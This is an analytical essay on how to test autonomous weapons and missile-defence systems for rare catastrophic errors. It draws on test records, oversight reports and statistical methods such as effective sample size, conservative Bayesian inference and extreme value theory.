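Two forces can have the same average error rate and very different risks. Suppose each fights 100,000 engagements in a war. The first consists of soldiers who err independently, on average once in 10,000 engagements. They average ten errors, and the chance of more than 20 is only about one in 600. The second consists of autonomous weapons with a hidden fault that has a 1% chance of being triggered during the war. If it is triggered, they make 1,000 errors, and otherwise they make none. They also average ten errors, but they would appear perfect in 99 wars out of 100.

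*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) calls the worst kind of failure "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces. The cause might be a software error, hacking or an unexpected interaction with the surroundings. The damage depends on how long it takes someone to notice and stop the weapons, and a fleet could repeat the same mistake many times within minutes. Requiring a human to approve each engagement limits the damage. In Uruzgan, for example, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw people in the brightly coloured clothing that Afghan women often wear.

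Human errors are more varied, but they are not independent either. At Nasiriyah in 2003, a Marine company called in air support without knowing where another company was. A-10 aircraft attacked the other company at least eight times over about 20 minutes, and CNA says that US fire killed at least ten Marines. Several people acted on one false belief, much as several weapons might act on one software fault. The difference is probably one of scale, since an update can spread a fault to a whole fleet faster than one company's mistake can spread to every other company.

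Clustering also makes the comparison take longer. If errors come in bunches of ten, the standard deviation of the count rises by a factor of √10, so testers need ten times as many engagements, or 2 million instead of 200,000. A comparison of averages would still miss a rare shared fault, so testers would have to look for such faults separately.

### Machine logs

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that these weapons can at least record what their sensors detected, how they classified the target and when they fired. Investigators can replay an error, and engineers can correct it across the whole fleet with one update, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers a few at a time. This is a real advantage, but the uniformity that lets one update fix every weapon also makes shared faults dangerous.

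A weapon's log records what the weapon detected, which may not be what was there. If a munition mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, its log will show a successful attack on an armoured vehicle, so somebody still has to find out what the munition hit.

Human error rates can also fall, so a weapon that made fewer errors than soldiers did in 2008 might not have done so by 2012. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations, partly so that troops had to make fewer decisions under pressure. According to CNA, civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the mission. At another Army training centre, friendly fire fell by about 40% after the Gulf War, which observers attributed to commanders checking more carefully before they allowed units to fire.

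Better records can also make a weapon look worse than people. The Gulf War's friendly-fire figures looked so bad partly because US forces could identify more of their own mistakes. Some weapons had video cameras, and depleted uranium rounds left marks that only American weapons could have made. Comparing a fully logged weapon with soldiers whose errors mostly go unrecorded would repeat this problem.

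### What a usable human baseline would require

The fairest comparison would put people and weapons in the same situations, with the same information and the same rules for opening fire. Researchers would have to specify what kind of people were being compared, including their training and how long they had been awake. The researchers would also have to know what each target really was.

The comparison would also need to count failures to fire. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers sort decisions into correct shootings, correct restraint, wrongful shootings and failures to shoot an armed suspect. The comparison should require the weapon to stop about as many real threats as the people do, so that it cannot get a better result by never firing.

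Air defence is probably the best place to start. Radars already record aircraft tracks, and flight records can often show what the aircraft were. Crews in a simulator and the weapon's software could judge the same 370,000 tracks. If 200 crews each judged 100 tracks a day, they would finish in under three weeks. But the crews would know that no real airliner was at risk, and few would be as frightened as the crew of the Vincennes. To find out how much this matters, the Navy could also record crews' decisions at sea, including the many times they correctly hold their fire.

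Error rates in infantry combat would be much harder to measure. Body cameras could capture some decisions, but often nobody will know whether a person who ran away was armed. For soldiers like Ramos's, even a baseline accurate to within a factor of ten would be a considerable achievement.

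## How many live trials weapons programmes run, and how much each one counts

Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a weapon errs no more than once in 10,000 trials. The main US missile-defence programmes have each made fewer than 60 attempts to hit a test target in about 20 years. Cheap drones could make 30,000 flights within days, but flights made in batches over one range count as far fewer independent trials.

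### Interceptors

THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) is a US Army system that destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them. POGO's *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice* counts 12 intercepts in 12 attempts from 2007 to 2015, which the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, advertised as a 100% success rate. But with only 12 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is still 22%.

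The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) adds one hit from 2006 and three from 2017 to 2019. It also covers Aegis, which fires interceptors from ships, and Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which protects the United States from long-range missiles. Subtracting these systems' results from the agency's overall total leaves 31 hits in 36 attempts for PAC-3, Patriot's missile-defence interceptor.

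| System | Attempts | Hits | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD, 2007–2015 | 12 | 12 | 22% |
| THAAD, 2006–2019 | 16 | 16 | 17% |
| Patriot PAC-3, to 2021 | 36 | 31 | 27% |
| Aegis, 2002–2021 | 55 | 44 | 31% |
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense, 1999–2019 | 19 | 12 | 58% |

Lockheed Martin's *THAAD Media Kit* now lists 17 intercepts in 17 attempts, but in one of them the system fired a Patriot missile. According to POGO, no THAAD interceptor has flown in a test since fiscal year 2019, because the batteries were needed for operations in the Middle East.

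Programmes run few live trials partly because interceptors are expensive. POGO puts a THAAD interceptor at $15.5 million and the latest Patriot interceptor at $4.2 million, though Lockheed's $9.8 billion contract in 2025 for 1,970 of the Patriot missiles implies about $5 million each. Setting an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the error rate takes 299 shots without an error, which would cost about $4.6 billion in THAAD interceptors, excluding targets. Firing 30,000 would cost $465 billion. At THAAD's actual pace of 16 shots in 13 years, even 299 shots would take more than 240 years.

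Some programmes plan far fewer shots. The US Air Force has cut the test programme for a hypersonic cruise missile from seven flights to five, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). If all five succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate will be 45%, compared with 35% if all seven had flown and succeeded. FlightGlobal reported that a new missile that homes in on radars succeeded in one of three tests at a California range in fiscal 2025.

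Combat provides more shots to study, and the Missile Defense Agency has learned a good deal from them, but the results are hard to check. NTI's *Global Missile Defense Race*, a database of missile-defence tests and combat use, lists what the firing state claimed separately from what the compilers could confirm, and marks many outcomes "unverified".

### Hitting the right target and refusing the wrong one

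All these bounds are on the rate of misses, which are not catastrophic engagement errors. The agency's record has one column for results, headed "Hit". A test with only an enemy missile in the sky gives the weapon no chance to shoot down an airliner, so it does not count as a trial for that error. Without any trials that do count, the upper bound on the rate of that error is 100%, however many missiles the weapon has hit.

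These tests seem rarely to include anything the weapon should not attack. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the operational test office's review of fiscal 2024, lists 33 flight, laboratory, simulation and cyber tests, about ten of which involved live shots. None of the descriptions mentions a friendly or civilian aircraft that the weapon had to leave alone, although the office's classified reports may contain more. In one test an Aegis ship had to pick out a missile from among countermeasures, but a mistake would have wasted an interceptor without harming anyone.

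The agency also leaves out "no-tests", in which the target malfunctioned and nobody launched an interceptor. THAAD has had four. The agency does not report whether the software or the test director prevented the launch, though this would be useful to an analyst interested in restraint.

Testing whether a weapon holds fire when it should could be much cheaper than testing whether it hits, because the weapon does not need to fire. In April 2018, Patriot and THAAD tracked a real ballistic missile target and only simulated the launches, according to DOT&E. Testers could do the same with friendly aircraft, paying for some flying hours instead of a $4.2 million missile. The price of interceptors therefore does little to justify how rarely trials include targets the weapon should not engage, although it does explain why there are so few shots.

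### Cheap drones

Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. At that rate, 30,000 flights take less than four days. POGO cites estimates of $20,000 to $50,000 for an Iranian Shahed attack drone, so using up 30,000 similar weapons would cost $600 million to $1.5 billion. Testers would spend much less if they flew the drones without warheads and landed them afterwards.

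If none of the 30,000 flights ended in a catastrophic error, the upper bound on the rate of such errors would be 1 in 10,000 per flight. But human pilots fly most of Ukraine's drones, and their record is weak evidence about autonomous software. Errors on a battlefield also often go unrecorded.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that forces can test cheap, software-driven drones in the field and update them quickly, whereas a new fighter probably warrants years of evaluation. This approach makes sense for finding out whether a drone gets through jamming, but it is less attractive for testing for catastrophic errors, because each failed trial harms people near the target.

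Testing elsewhere may take place in conditions that are too easy. The US military bought Switchblade attack drones under the Replicator Initiative, a Pentagon effort to field drones quickly. The Carnegie Endowment reports that their initial testing was too limited to prepare them for the electronic warfare in Ukraine, where they underperformed. More flights under the same conditions would have improved the bound without revealing the weakness. UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused* describes a later trial of long-range attack drones, held on a single dirt range in Alaska with a handful of companies.

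### Trials that come in batches

Suppose testers fly a munition past civilian vehicles 100 times a day for 30 days, and it never attacks one. If those 3,000 trials were independent, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of such attacks. But each day's flights share the same weather, range and probably the same few vehicles. If the munition recognises a bus at ten in the morning, it will probably recognise it again at eleven, so the second flight adds little evidence.

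Let n be the total number of trials, m the number in each group and r the correlation between two trials in the same group. The correlation is 0 if their outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The formula comes from adding up variances. If the m trials in a group are independent, the variance of the number of failures is m times the variance of one trial. If each pair of trials has correlation r, this adds a further m(m − 1)r times the variance of one trial, because each of the m trials is correlated with m − 1 others. The total variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent trials, so the test is only as precise as a smaller number of independent trials would be.

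For groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 3,000 trials count as about 275. The same 3,000 trials are worth more if testers spread them over more days:

| Trials per day | Days | Effective sample size at r = 0.1 | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 1,579 | 1 in 530 |
| 100 | 30 | 275 | 1 in 92 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 30 | 1 in 10 |

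One day of testing never counts as more than 1/r independent trials, or ten in this example, however many flights the testers add. At 100 flights a day, they would need about 327 days to get the equivalent of 3,000 independent trials.

The formula is exact for the variance of the average but approximate for a bound based on zero failures. It works well if the errors come from occasional bad days. For example, if the munition never errs in clear air, but haze covers the range on 9.5% of days and makes it err in 11% of those days' trials, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 96 and the correlation within a day is about 0.1. It has a 5% chance of getting 30 clear days in a row and passing every trial, so the true bound is close to the formula's 1 in 92. If the failure rate varied more smoothly from day to day (following a beta distribution), the same correlation would give a bound of about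 1 in 230.

Testers also have to choose a value for r, which they can't estimate directly from a test without failures. They could check whether the software's confidence in its classifications tends to be similar across trials on the same day, but this is only a rough guide. It seems wiser to report the bound for several values of r than to assume that r is zero.

Trials can be too similar because of their targets as well as their dates. Mostly Missile Defense's *THAAD Flight and Intercept Tests Since 2005* (2016) reports that THAAD's first test against a medium-range missile was due in 2012, but the programme cancelled it over budget concerns and "test efficiency". THAAD had already made nine intercepts, so all nine must have been against shorter-range missiles. They are better evidence of how THAAD performs against other short-range missiles than of how it performs against different targets.

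Using more copies of the weapon doesn't help much either. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, perhaps simultaneously across a whole force. (This is David Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the Pentagon, not the philosopher Robert Sparrow.)

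### When the software changes

A bound applies only to the version of the weapon that was tested, and each version may get few live shots. Patriot's PDB-8 software build was meant to improve aircraft identification and reduce false tracks, the two problems behind the 2003 shootdowns. DOT&E's review of fiscal 2018 lists one flight test of the build that year, in which Patriot hit two ballistic missile targets over White Sands, New Mexico. Two hits in two attempts give a bound of 78% on the miss rate, and neither attempt tested whether the build was better at recognising friendly aircraft. Other parts of the operational test revealed new problems in how crews worked with the system.

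A later build had a flight test in June 2025 against one manoeuvring target. The Carnegie Endowment mentions failed THAAD tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020. These tests are not in the record of 16 hits in 16 attempts, presumably because no THAAD interceptor flew.

Software updates are becoming more frequent. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) notes that the US Navy has updated combat software on ships during a deployment. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating.

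If engineers change only the code that reports battery level, and can show that this code cannot affect targeting, the old trials should still count. Retraining a target recogniser on new pictures is different because it can change how the recogniser classifies any object, including objects that the old version classified correctly.

Even then, testers may be able to carry over the old result. The new version can err only where the old one also erred or where the two give different answers, so

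new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose 30,000 trials without a failure have put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the old version's failure rate. Testers then run both versions on recorded sensor data from 3 million other objects, and the versions never disagree about whether to fire. The disagreement rate is then at most about 1 in a million, so the new version's failure rate is at most about 1.01 in 10,000. Each of the first two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the third is at least 90%. If the versions do disagree, testers need to identify only the objects they disagree on, and can ignore cases where the new version correctly held its fire.

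This argument holds only if the recordings are independent and have the same mix of situations as the original trials, and if engineers did not use them to train the update. Replaying recordings is also less informative for a drone that chooses its own route, because a different decision early in the flight would have changed what the drone saw afterwards. If the software keeps learning after it enters service, there may be no fixed version to compare.

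### Situations that no test plan covers

Testers try to avoid wasting trials on near-repeats by listing the factors that might matter, such as range, weather and type of target, and choosing a small set of combinations that reveals the effect of each. This works well when results change smoothly. For example, a gun that is accurate at one kilometre and at three will probably be accurate at two.

Sparrow and colleagues argue that such designs cannot guarantee adequate coverage of the situations an autonomous system may face. The system's behaviour depends on combinations of sensor inputs, memory, mission and possible actions, and a small change in any of them can produce a completely different decision. Twenty factors with five settings each give about 95 trillion combinations, and trying each one once would take about 29 million years at Ukraine's 9,000 flights a day. A good design could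 cover every pair of settings in fewer than 100 trials, but it could easily miss an error that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet road and a bus towing a trailer.

The paper also says that there are too many combinations to test even a representative sample. That seems too strong. An opinion poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a country of 100 million as in one of 1 million, and 30,000 trials drawn at random from the situations of a war would support the same bound however many situations there were. The paper also raises a more serious difficulty, which is that nobody is likely to know how probable each situation is, "even in the absence of an adversary", and testers cannot draw a random sample without those probabilities.

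Sparrow and colleagues do not extend this to every automatic device. Ordinary testing works for anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold. A weapon that fires at anything approaching a ship above a certain speed may be more like the brakes than like a drone that interprets a street scene.

For more complicated systems, they recommend recording how the software reached each decision as well as what it did. Suppose a munition flies past a bus without attacking. The trial is some evidence about buses in general if the logs show that the software recognised the bus, but it is evidence of very little if they show that dust hid the bus from the camera. Testers would then combine these findings with design analysis and test results in a written argument that the weapon is dependable, much as engineers already do for explosives. Deciding how much confidence to place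 in that argument takes judgment, so somebody independent of the programme needs to examine it.

### The US operational test office

In the United States, the armed services run most weapons tests. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, reviews their test plans and reports the results to Congress. It can object when a programme plans too little testing. In December 2024 it rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan for lacking resources for future flight tests, according to *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, DOT&E's review of fiscal 2025.

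In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. His reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), were that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

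GAO also found that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing or ended, so the fall does not entirely reflect reduced oversight. But the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had to cover programmes outside their expertise, and Breaking Defense mentions a gap in expertise on electronic warfare, which Switchblade's testers underestimated.

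The office also lost outside help. GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. CBS News reported that at one point the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses told staff he had received notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office.

The cuts make it less likely that an independent expert will notice when there are too few live trials, though they may not have reduced the number of trials, since the office does not run them. The office's observers attended 13 of the 33 missile-defence test events in fiscal 2024 and 5 of 22 in fiscal 2025. Most of the 2025 events took place before the cuts, so the cuts cannot explain the whole decline in attendance.

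Newer weapons may get the least scrutiny. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which fields weapons faster by skipping some of the usual steps (Scanlon 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid testing that the law requires. GAO identified this risk but did not report a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the office had missed.

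Hegseth has defended the general approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This trade is reasonable when the risk is that a new interceptor misses more often than expected, because troops without any interceptor are worse off. It is worse for rare catastrophic errors, because early use may not reveal them and they may kill civilians who gained nothing from the weapon's earlier arrival.

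In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covered a later GAO report on the Pentagon's AI projects. Officials had told GAO that the projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for target recognition.

Outsiders now find it harder to check any of this. On 30 July 2026 the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website, which led to a public dispute in August. The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security, according to POGO. An official also cited fears that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

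The concern has some basis. An enemy might find it useful to read in the reports, for example, that missile-defence tests have included too little realistic electronic attack. But the office already puts sensitive details in classified reports, and POGO points out that the law requires an unclassified annual report, published online. The measure was also ineffective, at least at first, because anyone who knew the old web addresses could still open the files on 17 August. Foreign intelligence services probably saved copies years ago.

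## Using prior evidence and near misses to reduce the number of trials

A programme that can afford only a few hundred live trials can try to make up for the missing trials with other evidence. Its engineers have analysed the design and tested the parts, and they may have built similar weapons before. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the trial results. Testers can also multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards, or extrapolate from near misses to disasters.

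### Updating a belief

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before the trials. If the weapon then completes n independent trials without a failure, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that a weapon with that rate would complete all n trials without failing. The assessor then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the revised probability of each rate.

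Suppose only two failure rates are possible, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the assessor thinks them equally likely. A weapon with the higher rate has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and one with the lower rate has a 97% chance. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.05), or about 95%. Unlike a classical confidence level, this is the probability that this particular weapon has the lower rate, but it is only as reliable as the assessor's initial 50%.

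In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out what a clean record is worth to someone who knows almost nothing else. It supports only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. To derive this for trials, let "almost nothing" mean that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of m more clean trials after n clean ones is then

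∫(1 − p)^(n + m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If m equals n, the answer is just over one half. For a 95% chance of no catastrophic error in a war with N opportunities for one, testers would need about 19N clean trials. The classical count was 58N because it required 95% confidence as well as a 95% chance.

The result assumes that trials are independent and that neither the weapon nor its use changes. It also depends on which prior represents ignorance about the failure rate. The flat prior gives failure rates above and below 50% equal probability, which is very pessimistic about a modern weapon. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives about 71% instead of 50%.

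Littlewood and Strigini's main example was the airliner. Strigini (2025) recalls in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to the case for an accident rate of one in a billion hours. People who were confident in that figure after those flights must have been nearly as confident before them.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most assessors could not defend a probability for every possible failure rate, but they might be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and choosing one for mathematical convenience can add unjustified assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, instead uses whichever of these priors gives the least confidence in the final claim.

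Let b be the limit the weapon must meet, ε a stricter goal that its engineers aimed for, and θ the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it. If all n trials are clean, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, because that is the rate within the goal least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above b, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce one. The result is

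confidence in the limit = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

and the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence is approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε)

The 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to Kalra and Paddock's question about automated cars. The limit was the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal was a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. By the formula above, the two methods require the same mileage when prior confidence is about 49%, so an assessor with less confidence than that needs more miles than the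 classical calculation requires.

A 90% prior might be based on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and contains no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. Zhao and colleagues also suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out sound.

However, a single death can eliminate this saving. For a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula requires the 90% assessor to see about 186 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to 3.9 billion miles. This is because the death changes which prior is the worst. Under the new one, a car that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it. Even miles without a death can't support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor hasn't specified how likely lower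 rates are.

Software updates also require more test driving. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs to drive about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is 80% confident, it needs to drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because too little of the assessor's 90% confidence that the old version met the goal carries over to the new one.

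### What the prior contributes to a weapon's case

Suppose a weapon must have a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and its engineers aimed for 1 in 100,000. The classical requirement is about 30,000 clean trials. The conservative Bayesian requirement depends on prior confidence in the goal:

| Prior confidence that the weapon meets the goal | Clean trials for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
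| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 94% | 2,100 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the weapon is good saves more than 21,000 trials, but most of the final confidence was there before testing. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 8,300 clean trials raise these only to 19 to 1, or 95%. Reaching odds of 9 to 1 from even odds by testing alone would have taken about 24,400 clean trials. An assessor who started at 50% would reach only 68% after the same 8,300 trials.

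Real programmes run far fewer trials. After 300 trials without a catastrophic error, an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand would be 90.2% confident. The official approving the weapon would be relying almost entirely on the prior, even if the briefing emphasised the trials.

Somebody therefore has to justify the 90%. The developer knows the design best but has the most to gain from a high figure. The officials who approve weapons under Directive 3000.09 would have to accept the figure, and they would need independent advice, such as from the operational test office. A good record among earlier weapons would be the most convincing evidence, but showing that even one of them met a goal of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials or recorded uses, so checking the prior statistically would take far more testing than the prior saves.

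Engineering arguments may justify high prior confidence in some parts of a weapon. A mechanism that physically prevents firing outside a fixed arc, for example, is simple enough to analyse thoroughly. It is much harder to justify 90% confidence that a neural network misidentifies fewer than one bus in 100,000, because nobody can yet verify such a network in the same way.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior also depends on the claim. It is different, for example, when a commander asks for the chance of getting through the next 10,000 engagements without a catastrophic error. With a 90% prior and 8,300 clean trials, their method puts that chance at about 88%, so 95% confidence in the limit does not mean a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophic errors in those engagements.

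### When the trials may be correlated

All these figures assume independent trials. When trials come in batches, testers can account for correlation by using a smaller effective sample size, but they have to choose a value for the correlation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who is unsure whether the trials are correlated. The model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability of a failure right after another failure. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster, and so do successes.

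In the extreme case, every trial has the same outcome as the first. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 trials then has almost a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length. This could happen if every test situation were easy, or if the testers' scoring method could not recognise an error.

Even a slight suspicion of this kind has a large effect. The following figures apply Salako and Zhao's worst-case formula to the same weapon, with a 90% prior:

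| Clean trials | Confidence in the limit if trials are certainly independent | With a 1% suspicion of positive correlation | With a 5% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 95% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| 22,000 | 98.5% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| 44,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 92.0% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 38% | 11% |

If evaluators start with a 5% suspicion that the test is faulty, no number of clean trials can raise their confidence that the weapon meets the goal to 95%. Beyond a certain point, more clean trials lower that confidence. A weapon that met the goal exactly would probably fail a few times in 500,000 independent trials, so a perfect record over that many trials begins to look like evidence of a faulty test.

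These are worst cases, and a less pessimistic assessor need not conclude that success makes a weapon look worse. If the weapon might have no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling to zero. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao also find that a few isolated failures can eventually help, because they rule out perfect correlation. But the results depend heavily on whether the tests are independent. In one of their examples, where the goal is a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, 100,000 clean tests give a 99% upper bound of about 1 in 21,000. A doubt of only 0.35% about independence raises that bound to 1 in 10.

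Testers can investigate some of the reasons for suspicion by slipping known errors into the recordings to see whether the scoring catches them, or by having an outside team choose the test situations. These checks would justify lowering the suspicion, but not to zero.

### Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards

Suppose a weapon fires only if three safeguards all permit it. A target classifier must label the object as hostile, a friend-or-foe system must receive no friendly reply to its coded radio signal, and the object must be inside a permitted area. If each safeguard wrongly permits fire at a friendly aircraft 1 time in 100, and they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a million.

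Testers could show that each of the three safeguards meets its limit by running 408 trials of it without a failure, for a total of about 1,200 trials instead of 3 million. They would use 98.3% confidence for each limit so that all three hold together with 95% confidence.

Suppose all three safeguards use the weapon's estimate of its own position. In 1 encounter in 1,000, jamming corrupts this estimate, and each safeguard then fails half the time. The chance that jamming occurs and all three fail is 0.001 × 0.5³, or 1 in 8,000. Including failures without jamming, the total is about 1 in 7,900, roughly 126 times the product. Each safeguard would still have an overall failure rate of 1 in 100, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

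The safeguards could also share a weakness for one type of object. An airliner does not carry the military equipment that gives the coded reply, so a system that relies only on that reply does not protect it, however well the system works for friendly fighters. Multiplying by the system's average failure rate would then make the weapon look 100 times safer for airliners than it is.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give a smaller example in a report on safety arguments for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Two vehicle detectors with separate cameras each miss 15% of vehicles, so together they should miss about 2% if their failures are independent. The researchers warn that developers must show this independence, and that the 2% will vary with conditions such as weather and time of day. Without assuming independence, testers can claim only that the pair misses at most 15%, the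 same as either detector alone.

Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing cannot confirm that safeguards fail independently when failure rates are very low, but testers can still look for known shared causes of failure. If they jammed the weapon above, all three safeguards would fail together in about one trial in eight, and 24 trials would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. Engineers could then give the geographic limit its own source of position data. Separate hardware and separate training data probably help against shared causes that nobody has thought of, but testers can't say by how much.

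### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory uses moderately rare events to estimate the probability of much rarer ones. Hydrologists can use it to estimate the height of a flood that nobody has yet seen. In traffic, researchers usually measure how many seconds remain before two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. They set a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and use how far each near miss falls below it to estimate the probability that the time reaches zero, which means a collision.

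For a high enough threshold, and under fairly general conditions, these excesses approximately follow a known family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If d is the distance from the threshold to a disaster, then

chance that a near miss becomes a disaster = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ determines how quickly the tail shrinks. If ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−d/σ). Researchers estimate σ and ξ from the near misses, then multiply the value of the expression by the number of near misses to predict the number of disasters.

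The method has had some success on roads. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated morning traffic at five intersections in Leeds. Crash predictions based on simulated near misses were in line with police records for 2021–2023 when the simulation used a model trained on real driving, but not when it used a standard rule-based model. With the trained model, near misses also gave better predictions than counting the simulated crashes, which predicted poorly.

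Other researchers have used data from automated cars' own sensors. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), one group estimated crash risk this way on major roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which used Waymo data, found the estimates reasonably precise, but some severe near misses fell outside the predicted ranges, which is a reason for caution when extrapolating further, to collisions.

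Suppose a weapon's software scores each aircraft and fires at a score of 100, and testers count any friendly aircraft that scores above 80 as a near miss. In 100,000 independent tracks of friendly aircraft, they record 100 near misses and no firings. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the near misses exceed 80, and estimate its scale σ at 4 and its shape ξ at zero. The estimated chance that a near miss becomes a firing is then e^(−5), or about 1 in 148, which implies about one firing per 148,000 friendly aircraft.

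With only 100 near misses, however, the 95% margin of error on ξ is about ±0.2. Across that range, even with σ refitted to each value of ξ, the estimated rate runs from one firing per 58,000 aircraft to one per 7.8 million. The rule of three, applied to the same 100,000 clean tracks, already gives an upper limit of 1 in 33,000. In this example, extrapolation lowers the upper limit by less than half and requires a strong assumption about the shape of the tail.

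This approach assumes that disasters are more extreme versions of near misses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of methods for automated driving, identifies only one significant threat to the approach, which is that the theory's mathematical conditions may not hold. Whether they hold depends partly on what is measured. Time to collision is a natural choice for cars, because two vehicles cannot collide without first coming close. A classifier's score has no such continuity, so a classifier might give 10,000 buses scores near 20 and then give 99.9 or 100 to one bus with an unusual load on its roof.

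Near misses may give warning of some catastrophic errors but not others, as the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show. Earlier "close calls" with friendly aircraft might have given some warning that Patriot would misidentify the Tornado. But measuring how close Patriot had come to misclassifying real aircraft would have revealed nothing about the false missile track and misunderstood order that led to the F-18 shootdown. Near misses that a supervisor stopped could also mislead if the disasters happen when the supervisor is absent or makes the same mistake as the software.

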